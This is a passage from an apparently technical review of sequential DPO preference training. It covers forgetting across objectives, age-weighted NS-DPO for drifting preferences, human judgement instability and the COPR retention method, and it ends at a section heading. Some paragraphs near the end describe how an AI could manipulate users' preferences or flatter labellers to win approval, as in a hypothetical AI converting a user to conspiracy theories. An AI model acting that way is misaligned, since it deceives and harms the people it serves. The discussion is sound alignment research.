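In six of the eight sequences, the quarter of pairs on which the model was most confident changed most. These pairs gained most on UltraFeedback but lost most when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF. The losses don't show that the second round mainly reversed what the model learned best in the first, because the sorting uses the model's total preference, including whatever the original model already favoured. The highest quarter also tends to include pairs that the first round happened to push unusually far, and some of these would probably fall back after any further training.

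Verbosity appears to get worse in the first table and better in the second. The results differ because the first table's margin sums log-probabilities over all tokens, which makes it depend on length, while the second's averages them. For example, a chosen answer of 400 tokens might have an average log-probability of −1.00, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens an average of −1.50. If these averages fall to −1.02 and −1.55, the per-token margin rises from 0.50 to 0.53, but the summed margin falls from −250 to −253. The choice of measure matters most for verbosity because its pairs are selected for their difference in elaboration.

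### Nearly orthogonal gradients

One explanation for forgetting is that the two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues paused the second round several times and measured the cosine of the angle between the current gradient and the gradient of the first objective's loss on a fixed batch of pairs. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

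The average cosine between the gradients was between −0.007 and +0.028 in the eight sequences, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. Bhandari and colleagues take this as evidence against direct opposition and suggest indirect causes such as drift, unequal signals or the second round containing no first-round pairs. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the adapter's parameters and one fixed batch.

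Even that may be too generous. A small step of size $\eta$ along the new objective's gradient changes the old objective's loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\,\eta\, \lVert g_{\text{old}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{new}} \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. With gradients of equal length and a cosine of −0.007, the old loss would rise by only 0.7% as much as the new loss falls. Yet in the sequence with that cosine, helpfulness on HH-RLHF lost about half as much margin as harmlessness gained. Losses and margins are not the same thing, but the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the cosine misses most of the interference.

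Gradients for two conflicting objectives can be almost perpendicular. In a space of 84 million dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.0001, and a gradient from a small batch contains a lot of noise from its particular examples. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a signal shared by all pairs for that objective and random noise ten times as long. Even if the two signals point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine between the gradients is only about −0.01.

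UltraFeedback provides a check on the method. The second round clearly helped the first objective there, so the cosines should have been well above zero, but they were +0.004 and −0.001. Since the method missed such strong cooperation, it can't rule out conflict. Each run also contributed only five to eight measurements.

In a second test, Bhandari and colleagues compared the adapter after the first round with the change made in the second, and these were nearly perpendicular too. However, a LoRA adapter consists of pairs of matrices, and by default the software they used starts one matrix of each pair with random values and the other with zeros. For an adapter of this size, the random values alone form a vector with a length of about 48.9, and the adapters after the first round had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. If Bhandari and colleagues kept the default, almost all of what they compared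 the second change against was random numbers from before training, and a perpendicular result would be expected whatever the objectives. Comparing the change in the second round with the change in the first would be a better test.

### A new subject with the same objective

Qi and colleagues cite catastrophic forgetting as a reason for their competing-module method, but the plain DPO baseline in their experiment showed no forgetting. They trained the model on a dataset of Reddit summaries, first on posts about relationships and then on posts in 28 other categories. A separate reward model scored its summaries of relationship posts before and after the second round.

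| Model | Adapter rank | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16 | 5.750 | 5.773 |
| GPT-2 small | 256 | 5.754 | 5.766 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 5.809 | 5.816 |
| Llama 3 | 256 | 5.801 | 5.805 |

All four scores rose slightly, by much less than the variation between the five trials. The reinforcement learning baselines in the same experiment showed no forgetting either. Qi and colleagues' own method raised the first-task score for GPT-2 small from 5.756 to 6.398, but this was further improvement on the task, not recovery of performance lost under DPO.

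The result makes sense because only the subject of the posts changed, and a good summary of a relationship post has much the same qualities as a good summary of most other posts. But the published comparison doesn't include a score for the model before its first round of DPO, so it's unclear whether that round taught the model much that it could lose.

### Longer sequences and generated answers

The loss of earlier preferences looks much worse in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2024). Lou, Zhang and colleagues introduce a method for retaining those preferences and compare it with plain sequential DPO, using LoRA adapters on Llama 2 and a reset reference model. To make the objectives conflict, they added refusals to PKU-SafeRLHF as examples of completely harmless but unhelpful answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness for two passes over the data and on harmlessness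 for five.

The refusal rate was highest after the first pass on harmlessness, when the model refused to answer 62.5% of 200 safe questions. It fell to 30.5% after the second pass and rose to 46.0% by the fifth. The altered data rewarded refusals, so this is an extreme case of a new objective contradicting the old one.

A second test used four rounds of preferences that did not contradict each other. Lou and colleagues invented four special tokens and assigned one to each round. The chosen response always contained that round's token, while the other three tokens appeared at random in 10% of responses, chosen and rejected alike. A model that learned all four preferences would put all four tokens in every answer. After the last round, the first round's token appeared in 10.7% of the model's answers, the second's in 1.3%, the third's in 0% and the fourth's in 99.7%.

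This result is hard to reconcile with the ideal target for a reset reference, which keeps every past reward at full weight. The later pairs did not favor dropping the earlier tokens. But nearly all the responses in those pairs lacked the first token, so they no longer resembled what the model had learned to write, and training on them did not reinforce that token. The test is artificial, and each round taught a single surface feature that may be unusually easy to overwrite.

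The difference was smaller with more natural objectives. Lou and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity from HelpSteer2, one after the other. Their retention method beat sequential DPO 57.3%, 55.3% and 57.6% of the time on the first three objectives, and 49.4% on the last. Sequential DPO was therefore weaker on every objective except the most recent one. These figures compare the two methods and do not measure how far either fell from its own earlier level.

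Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, trained a Llama 3 model on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, in that order, and compared the three rounds with the starting model. Each round used about 10,000 preference pairs. The harmlessness pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the others came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The table gives the results for the DPO baseline.

| Measure | Before DPO | After three rounds, UltraFeedback | After three rounds, HelpSteer2 |
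|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 46.7% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Win rate for helpfulness | 50.0% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 67.0 | 66.5 |

Most of the benefit of harmlessness training seems to have disappeared by the end. In a separate experiment with only harmlessness and helpfulness (using HelpSteer2 for helpfulness), the harmless rate was 71.2% after DPO. If the two experiments are comparable, the third round lowered the harmless rate by about 19 points, even though truthfulness doesn't obviously conflict with refusing harmful requests.

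This seems to contradict Bhandari and colleagues, who found that accuracy on harmlessness preferences from the same source stayed at 96% after helpfulness training. The two studies differ in several ways, including the starting model, the data for the later rounds, and the measure. Bhandari and colleagues scored stored responses, while Lin and colleagues tested answers that the model generated. A stored pair can keep a high margin while likelihood displacement makes unsafe answers outside the pair more likely.

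A high margin on the old pairs is therefore only weak evidence that the updated model is safe. Developers also need to send it harmful requests and read its responses.

The experiments by Bhandari, Qi and Lou and their colleagues all used LoRA adapters, so there is little direct evidence on sequential DPO that updates all of a model's weights. The sequential baseline in *LifeAlign* includes supervised fine-tuning on each task, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO.

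### Knowledge from before preference training

A round of DPO can also damage abilities that no preference pair covered, such as knowledge of history. The idea of tracking individual test items comes from research on this kind of loss. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so a benchmark average can hide losses. They count a question as forgotten if the model answers it correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, and call the reverse backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition of backward transfer instead lets gains and losses cancel.

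On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. If a model doesn't know an answer and picks one of $k$ options at random, it may be right once and wrong the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. The first factor is the share of questions it got right by guessing, and the second is the share it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 16% of questions going from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 2 points of each, which leaves 14% forgetting and 4% backward transfer. The 10-point drop in the average understates how much the model lost.

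Bhandari and colleagues do not need to correct for guessing when they test preference pairs, because they calculate the log-probabilities of fixed responses. But a pair has no single point at which it counts as forgotten, so they track how much its margin changes.

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning caused moderate gains in mathematics and low to moderate forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. They had expected much more forgetting, based on the continual learning literature. Models trained on narrow data forgot more. OpenCodeReasoner, which specializes in code, forgot a lot in many areas, while the OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, forgot less.

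Some of the apparent forgetting occurred because the model still had the knowledge but did not answer in the format the test required. After training on code, for example, a model might answer a question about a US president with a program that contains the president's name.

These results are only indirect evidence about DPO because Harmon and colleagues compare models from before and after the whole instruction-tuning process. The tuned models do include Llama 3.1, from the family that Meta trained with repeated DPO. *Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline with two rounds of DPO. The first trains on broad preferences, and the second starts from the resulting model and specializes it for long research tasks. The developers chose DPO because it tended to preserve general ability much better than supervised fine-tuning, which could quickly degrade it even when they included replayed general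 data. That comparison doesn't show whether the preferences from the first DPO round survived the second.

### Predicting the loss from single rounds

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the effect on earlier preferences depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their signals are and which comes first. Their data allow a more exact prediction, because after each first round they also tested the objective not yet trained on. These tests measure the side effect that training on one objective alone has on the other. For each objective, the table compares the final margins in both orders with the sum of this side effect and the gain from the objective's own round.

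| Objective | Own round alone | Other round alone | Sum | Measured when trained first | Measured when trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
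| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

In 13 of the 16 cases, the measured margin is within 15% of the sum. A simple explanation is that both rounds changed the weights only slightly, and the effects of small changes roughly add up. The ideal target for a reset reference also adds rewards, but these single-pass runs probably stopped well short of it.

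On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in a model that had already learned helpfulness and by 0.508 in one that had not. The drop was therefore a side effect that harmlessness training has with or without earlier helpfulness training, rather than a specific erasure of what the first round had taught. The helpfulness margin fell more than the harmlessness margin because harmlessness training has the larger side effect, regardless of the order of training.

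The order of the objectives matters less than it appears to in the first table. Reversing the order changed an objective's final accuracy by at most 3.8 points. The sampling error for each accuracy is about 1.5 points with 1,000 test pairs and over 2 points with the smaller HelpSteer2 test sets, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Bhandari and colleagues also list only one random seed for training.

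When an objective has a large margin, a given side effect removes a smaller share of it, as happened with verbosity. But an objective with a strong signal can also disturb a weaker one, as harmlessness did to helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. There, the average margin grew but accuracy fell, and the sum would have predicted only the growth.

Before a new round, a developer could use the same arithmetic by training the original model on the new batch alone and testing it on the old pairs. If the old margin falls, it will probably fall by a similar amount in the real sequence. This check may be unreliable for longer sequences or for generated text. In Lou and colleagues' four-token experiment, the model dropped the earlier tokens even though the later pairs were neutral about them.

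Bhandari and colleagues do not report a pooled run that trains on both objectives at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss on HH-RLHF comes from training in sequence and how much comes from a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that would arise with any training method.

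## When preferences reverse or drift

When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on a second objective, the labels for the first were still correct, so a fall in the old margins meant the model had got worse at the first objective. When people change their minds, the old margins should fall, but a retention score would still count this as forgetting. For example, if users tire of emoji, training on last year's pairs, which favor emoji, pushes the model the wrong way.

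### Opposite labels on one comparison

Suppose a reader preferred answer A to answer B last year and prefers B today. If $m$ is the margin in favour of B, the two labels add $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$ to the DPO loss. This sum is lowest at $m = 0$, so the policy ends up with the same log-probability gap between A and B as the reference model. The loss doesn't include the dates of the labels, so it treats a change of mind the same way as a labelling mistake.

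Few datasets contain the same comparison twice, so contradictions usually involve a feature that different pairs share. Last year's annotators might have preferred emoji in answers about cooking, while this year's reject them in answers about travel. Training on both sets then pushes the model both toward and away from using emoji in general. A flexible enough model could also fit every label by using emoji for cooking and avoiding them for travel. Its loss would be low, but it would still follow last year's preference when writing recipes.

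### Weighting pairs by age

In the time-dependent reward that Son and colleagues propose, the chance that people prefer one response at time $t$ depends on the difference between the two rewards at that time. The derivation of DPO works as before for the reward at the present time $T$. The developer has no labels from time $T$, though, only older ones, so the loss gives each pair a weight that shrinks with its age:

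$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\big(m_\theta^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time when pair $i$ was labeled, $m_\theta^{(i)}$ is that pair's margin, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest pairs, from time $T-1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair 50 steps older has a weight of about 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO. Son and colleagues call the method non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It trains on the pooled data with unequal weights and needs no more computation than DPO.

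For the reader who changed their mind, the best margin now favours the newer label by $k \log(1/\gamma)$, where $k$ is the number of steps between the two labels. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the margin is about 2.6, which corresponds to a 93% chance of preferring B.

The next table adds two more batches that favour B to the example in which labellers favoured A in three batches and B in the fourth. It compares pooled training with NS-DPO at $\gamma = 0.5$ and with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent batches (here two) and weights them equally.

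| Batch | Labellers preferring A | Policy writes A: pooled training | Policy writes A: window of two | Policy writes A: NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 27% | 55% | 27% | 37% |
| 6 | 27% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

If thirty batches rather than three had favoured A, pooled training would need thirty reversed batches to reach 50%. NS-DPO would reach 50% after one reversed batch and 38% after two, because it gives the oldest batches almost no weight.

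This speed also makes training more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose there is one label per step, the first nine favour A, and the newest favours B only because someone misclicked. The estimated chance of preferring B is then 10% with pooled training, 12% with NS-DPO at $\gamma = 0.95$, and 50% with NS-DPO at $\gamma = 0.5$.

Blending the original and latest models into one reference also makes old preferences fade by a constant factor per round. However, this method adds up the rewards from each round, so with $\rho = 0.5$ the policy would write A 85% of the time after three batches in which only 73% of labellers chose it. NS-DPO averages the labels and stays at 73%, but the developer has to store the pairs from every earlier batch.

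### A bound for drifting preferences

Son and colleagues prove a limit on NS-DPO's regret, meaning the average reward its policy loses compared with the best policy for present preferences. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\tilde{O}\big(d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B_T$ bounds the total drift. To measure drift, Son and colleagues take the distance between the best policy's parameters at one time step and the next, and add up these distances. Four times as much drift doubles the limit on regret, and halving the limit takes sixteen times as many comparisons. For standard methods with unchanging preferences, four times as many are enough.

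The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights, whereas a language model also changes its features as it trains. The developer must know $B_T$ in advance, because the proof sets $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. The proof also requires a similar number of comparisons at every time step and responses from the reference model that vary along every feature. The analysis includes a penalty on large parameters, which keeps margins finite when all labels agree.

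These conditions make the guarantee weak when drift never stops. Each time step supplies a similar number of comparisons, so $n$ grows in proportion to the length of the history. If preferences drift at a steady rate, total drift $B_T$ also grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound on regret rises as $n^{1/4}$. A longer history improves the guarantee only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, as when a long history contains a single reversal.

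### Experiments with simulated drift

The first experiment used a log-linear policy with eight parameters and 16 possible responses. It ran for 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each. The true preferences stayed fixed for the first third, moved gradually to a different set during the second, and stayed there for the last. NS-DPO and the sliding window both ended with much higher accuracy than ordinary DPO. A window of 33 steps, which matches the final stable period, came close to NS-DPO's accuracy but took longer to train. Son and colleagues explain that NS-DPO can still learn from the older comparisons.

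Window length mattered more than $\gamma$. A window of 10 steps slowed training, while long windows included outdated comparisons and lowered accuracy. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula from the proof would give a $\gamma$ of about 0.94.

Son and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured how often the implicit reward ranked new pairs correctly. One dataset used answers to survey questions about global issues. The labels followed opinions in the United States for the first third of the time steps, shifted gradually towards those in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and followed that country's opinions for the last third. The test set used new prompts. NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference to the accuracy of ordinary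 DPO.

In another test, two reward models labelled pairs from UltraFeedback in place of people, one before a change point and the other after it. Son and colleagues placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100 and varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed. The table shows how much of the total weight each method gave to current labels, calculated from $\gamma = 0.95$.

| Change at step | Weight on current labels: DPO | Weight on current labels: NS-DPO |
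|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

These weights help explain why NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy when the reward models disagreed on most pairs, while ordinary DPO failed to learn the current preferences. They also help explain why the gap between the two methods widened as the preference change moved closer to the present. However, at this $\gamma$, 13 steps of new labels would carry slightly less than half the total weight, so the outdated labels would still outweigh them.

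The third dataset used the harmless subset of HH-RLHF, with labels that first rewarded helpfulness and then safety. NS-DPO led by up to 20 points across this test and the UltraFeedback one, and by more than 10 points when the switch from helpfulness to safety was gradual. The published formula for the gradual switch appears to have its weights reversed. As printed, the reward would jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness and jump again at step 66.

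NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift, and also when the two reward models disagreed on up to 70% of pairs. Son and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use it without knowing whether preferences have changed.

In the HH-RLHF test with a sudden switch, however, they calculated $\gamma$ from the known change point. Their formula gives 0.86 for a change at step 66 and 0.76 for one at step 81, so every pair from before the change has a weight of about 1% or less. A developer who knew the date of the change could simply discard the older pairs. The survey and UltraFeedback tests are fairer because $\gamma$ was 0.95 throughout.

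All of the drift was simulated, and the language models were tested only on stored pairs. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy on stored pairs hardly correlates with the quality of the answers a model writes. Better evidence would come from having people judge the updated model's answers by their current preferences.

### Old preferences that still hold

Age is a poor guide to whether a preference is out of date. Suppose a developer collected pairs about refusing dangerous requests at step 1 and has since collected only pairs about style. At step 100, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the safety pairs have a weight of 0.6%. No later pair contradicts them, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but very slowly. In the time a style pair takes to reach a margin of 4, a safety pair would reach less than 0.2. The safety pairs would therefore do almost nothing to counteract any side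 effects of the style training on refusals.

The test without drift doesn't cover this case, because Son and colleagues assigned pairs to time steps at random. Recent steps therefore contained the same kinds of prompts as early ones, and down-weighting the early steps lost little. Their HH-RLHF test also has a convenient order, with safety as the newer preference. If helpfulness had been newer, NS-DPO would have scored well by discounting the safety labels.

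A window has a more abrupt version of the same weakness, since a safety pair drops from full weight to none overnight. Ordinary pooled training keeps the safety pairs, but it also keeps last year's preference for emoji. If the safety and emoji labels are equally old, no single value of $\gamma$ can phase out the emoji labels and keep the safety labels.

### How real judgements change

Studies with dated human judgements suggest that contradictory labels often don't reflect lasting change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons in each session, and six comparisons came back twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers differed from the person's usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.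 People were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's choices, using a loss adapted from DPO. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. In three of the four tests, errors for the least stable group became significantly more common as more time passed since training.

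Some participants came to rely more on the one feature they considered most important, perhaps because they had worked out what they valued or because they were tired. If they had worked out what they valued, their latest choices are the best guide, but if they were tired, the earlier choices are better and age weighting favours the wrong ones. Keswani and colleagues recommend reweighting for genuine change and noise-tolerant training for random variation, but they found that choices alone rarely show which is happening. The sessions covered at most two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about slower changes.

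*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines people in the PRISM dataset who rated the same chatbot reply inconsistently. One person rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" both 87 and 54. The paper classifies only one case (2%) as a genuine attitude that had not yet settled. Giving the latest rating the most weight in such data would mostly fit noise.

Over longer periods, people's standards can rise without any change in which answer they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only comparisons between models that did not change in that period. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or call both answers bad. The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by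 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among repeat voters, so newcomers can't fully explain the increase.

Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The stronger model's share had fallen during the first months of the data, in 2023, when there were few votes. DPO uses only the order of two responses, so its labels stay correct when people's standards rise, as long as people compare the responses side by side. But if a developer builds pairs from separate scores that people gave at different times, a good answer from this year could score lower than a mediocre one from last year, and DPO would learn the wrong order.

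*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses a similar problem in systems that learn from live human feedback. It forms preference pairs only from ratings given within the same five-second window, on the assumption that a person's standards hardly change in that time. A chatbot developer could use the same approach with windows of a few weeks.

The Arena result doesn't rule out reversals on particular features. Some voters may have turned against emoji while others turned against long introductions, and the effects on any two models could cancel out. The published votes contain no prompts or answers, so they can't be used to check this.

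### Finding and retiring outdated labels

The most direct way to learn whether people still hold an old preference is to ask them again. A developer could include a fixed set of old comparisons in every new batch and repeat some of them within the batch, as Keswani and colleagues did. Suppose people contradict themselves on 15% of comparisons within a week. The same rate after a year would be no sign of drift, but a rate of 40% would be good evidence of it.

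Researchers can also use repeated comparisons to correct for a rising standard. To adjust the votes on a model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Checking many topics at once also produces more false alarms. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, notes that change detection methods have to balance false alarms against delay. If a developer tests 200 topics at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, about ten will still set off an alarm. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but needs more labels to detect a real change, so outdated pairs stay in use for longer.

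Some changes cannot show up in ordinary data. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes systems that look the same before and after a change for as long as the current policy runs. For example, if a chatbot puts emoji in every answer, labellers never compare responses that differ in emoji use, so a change in how they feel about emoji would not appear in their labels.

A developer who knows which preferences have changed can set $\gamma$ by topic, for example $\gamma = 1$ for pairs about safety and $\gamma = 0.95$ for pairs about style. But a topic can contain both lasting and changing preferences, and a single pair can belong to two topics. If the chosen response is a correct refusal full of emoji, discounting the pair weakens the training signal for the refusal as well as for the emoji.

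Predicting preferences from separate attributes might help with such pairs. *PrefPalette* (2025) does this for Reddit comments and reports that its predictions held up better than other methods' on later data. In principle, a developer could then discount the attribute that changed and keep the others.

Developers can also retire labels explicitly by recording that a newer preference has replaced them. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, keeps such a record for simulated users. It tracks the day each preference last came up and includes outdated preferences among the wrong answer choices. These choices help distinguish assistants that failed to update a preference from those that never saw it. A preference dataset could similarly store each label's date, the feature it concerned and any label that replaced it.

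Removing a label from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it. With a reset reference, the old reward stays in the sum, and deleting the pair only prevents it from being added again. Training on the reversed label would counteract the old reward but could go too far. If people have just stopped caring about emoji, for example, reversed labels would teach the model to avoid them. Restarting from the original model and training on the remaining labels is cleaner.

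Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, compared restarting from the initial model each round with continuing from the previous round's model, over a much longer period. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on texts from each century since the thirteenth to stand in for people of the time. They then trained another model on each century's preferences in turn and scored how closely its values followed those of the stand-ins. DPO scored 7.03 when continuing and 6.91 when restarting, while RLHF scored 3.58 when continuing and 4.28 when restarting. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent, so the experiment doesn't settle which approach is better.

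### Which preferences should count

Better records can show that someone has changed their mind, but not whether the model should act on the new preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food. NS-DPO would favor the second request because it is newer, even though Alice made the first precisely to overrule requests like it.

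Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those a person holds at each moment | An AI can score well by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person holds at the end | Earlier objections to the AI's influence count for nothing |
| Those the person held at the start | The person can become locked into them |
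| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that path |
| Those held at each moment, with no AI influence allowed | Very little may be left for the AI to do |
| Those held now, ignoring all later effects | Harmful influence can still pay off immediately |
| One set singled out as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to hold, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

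Son and colleagues describe their method as a mixture of two of these. They treat present preferences as the correct ones, but people will use the finished model later, when those preferences are in the past.

Another example in the same paper shows why satisfaction at each moment can be a bad target. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each further one at +100. The total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so the AI does best by converting him. Most people would object to this, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a welcome influence. They would fit a student who hates practising the piano and comes to love it. The ratings therefore don't show whether the change was legitimate, just as the choices in the kidney study didn't show why people had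 changed.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any one rule will work in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people who have no such rule manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Changes caused by the model

The loss in a single round of DPO covers only the responses in the current pairs, so it does not reward a model for making people easier to please later. But a response can still be preferred because it influences the labeller during the comparison itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on human judgements can lead a model to win labellers over with flattery or a confident tone.

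Over several rounds, a model can also shape its future labels without any planning. A chatbot that uses emoji may get its users accustomed to them, and those users then supply the next batch of labels. NS-DPO makes this worse by giving the most weight to the newest labels, which the model has had the most time to influence. Collecting fresh labels doesn't necessarily help. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them, and a model retrained on his new preferences will supply them.

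*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) provides some evidence of such a loop outside simulations. It analyses real conversations with ChatGPT and finds that the range of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the idea that models reinforce what people already believe. But a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and a narrower range of ideas does not show that users' preferences between two answers changed.

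A developer could check whether the model is changing its users' preferences by also collecting labels from people who don't use it. If users and non-users both turn against emoji, the model is unlikely to be the cause. If only users come to prefer flattering answers, the developer has a reason not to give the users' newest labels the most weight.

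## Methods that retain earlier preferences

A developer who trains a model on this year's style labels also has to preserve what it learned from last year's safety labels. The simplest way to do this is replay, which mixes some of the earlier data into the new training data. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that many continual-learning methods fail to outperform replay under realistic conditions. They gave DPO and most of the other preference-learning methods they compared with COPR a replay sample of 5% of the earlier data.

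More elaborate methods store other data with the old pairs, such as target probabilities, adapters or past weight updates. They use more resources than replay, so a developer needs to know whether they retain more of the earlier preferences.

### COPR: target probabilities for old prompts

COPR (continual optimal policy regularization) replaces DPO's open-ended push with a fixed target. The optimal policy for each round multiplies the previous model's probabilities by an exponential of the new reward, but its normalizing sum $Z(x)$ covers every possible response. COPR avoids this sum by considering only the responses $Y$ that people ranked for a prompt. Their relative probabilities under the optimal policy form what Zhang and colleagues call the sampling distribution:

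$$P_t^{*}(y\mid Y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\, e^{\,r_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Suppose people ranked three responses, and the previous model gives them relative probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, from worst to best. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$, the target probabilities are 28%, 38% and 34%. COPR trains the policy to match these targets by minimizing the average squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's relative probabilities and the logarithms of the targets. An early version of COPR minimized a KL divergence instead, but Zhang and colleagues replaced it because it gives little weight to a response that the policy rarely writes, even if people ranked that response first.

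Matching these shares fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of the ranked responses. The loss would stay the same if every ranked response became a thousand times less likely, and DPO allows likelihood displacement for the same reason. COPR therefore adds a supervised fine-tuning term that raises the probability of the top-ranked response.

#### Where the reward comes from

The targets require numerical rewards, but people supply only a ranking. Zhang and colleagues derive the spacing between rewards from the first step of training a reward model. If all rewards start at zero, each comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount, so a response's reward depends on its wins minus its losses. For four ranked responses these differences are −3, −1, 1 and 3, which are evenly spaced. COPR uses the same spacing for any number of responses $J$, with $j = 1$ for the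 worst and $j = J$ for the best:

$$r(x, y_j) = s_x\,\frac{2j - J - 1}{J-1}, \qquad s_x \sim \text{Beta}(J-1,\, 2)$$

COPR draws the scale $s_x$ at random from a Beta distribution. The scale lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards are bounded. The Beta distribution comes from assuming that the responses' rewards are independent draws from a uniform distribution. Under that assumption, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards follows this Beta distribution after rescaling.

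As a result, the size of the reward does not reflect how strongly people preferred one response to another. For a pair, the target margin is $2s_x$, which is set by chance and averages 0.67. One pair in ten gets a target below 0.10 and one in ten gets a target above 1.37, margins that correspond to 53% and 80% of people preferring the chosen response. On pairs, COPR therefore resembles IPO with random variation added to the target margin, which IPO always sets to 0.5.

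The early version of COPR used a fixed reward that gave every pair a target margin of 1. The published version, which uses a random scale, scored slightly better on the same benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues also changed the fitting loss, so the improvement isn't evidence that the random scale helps.

#### Multipliers that respond to forgetting

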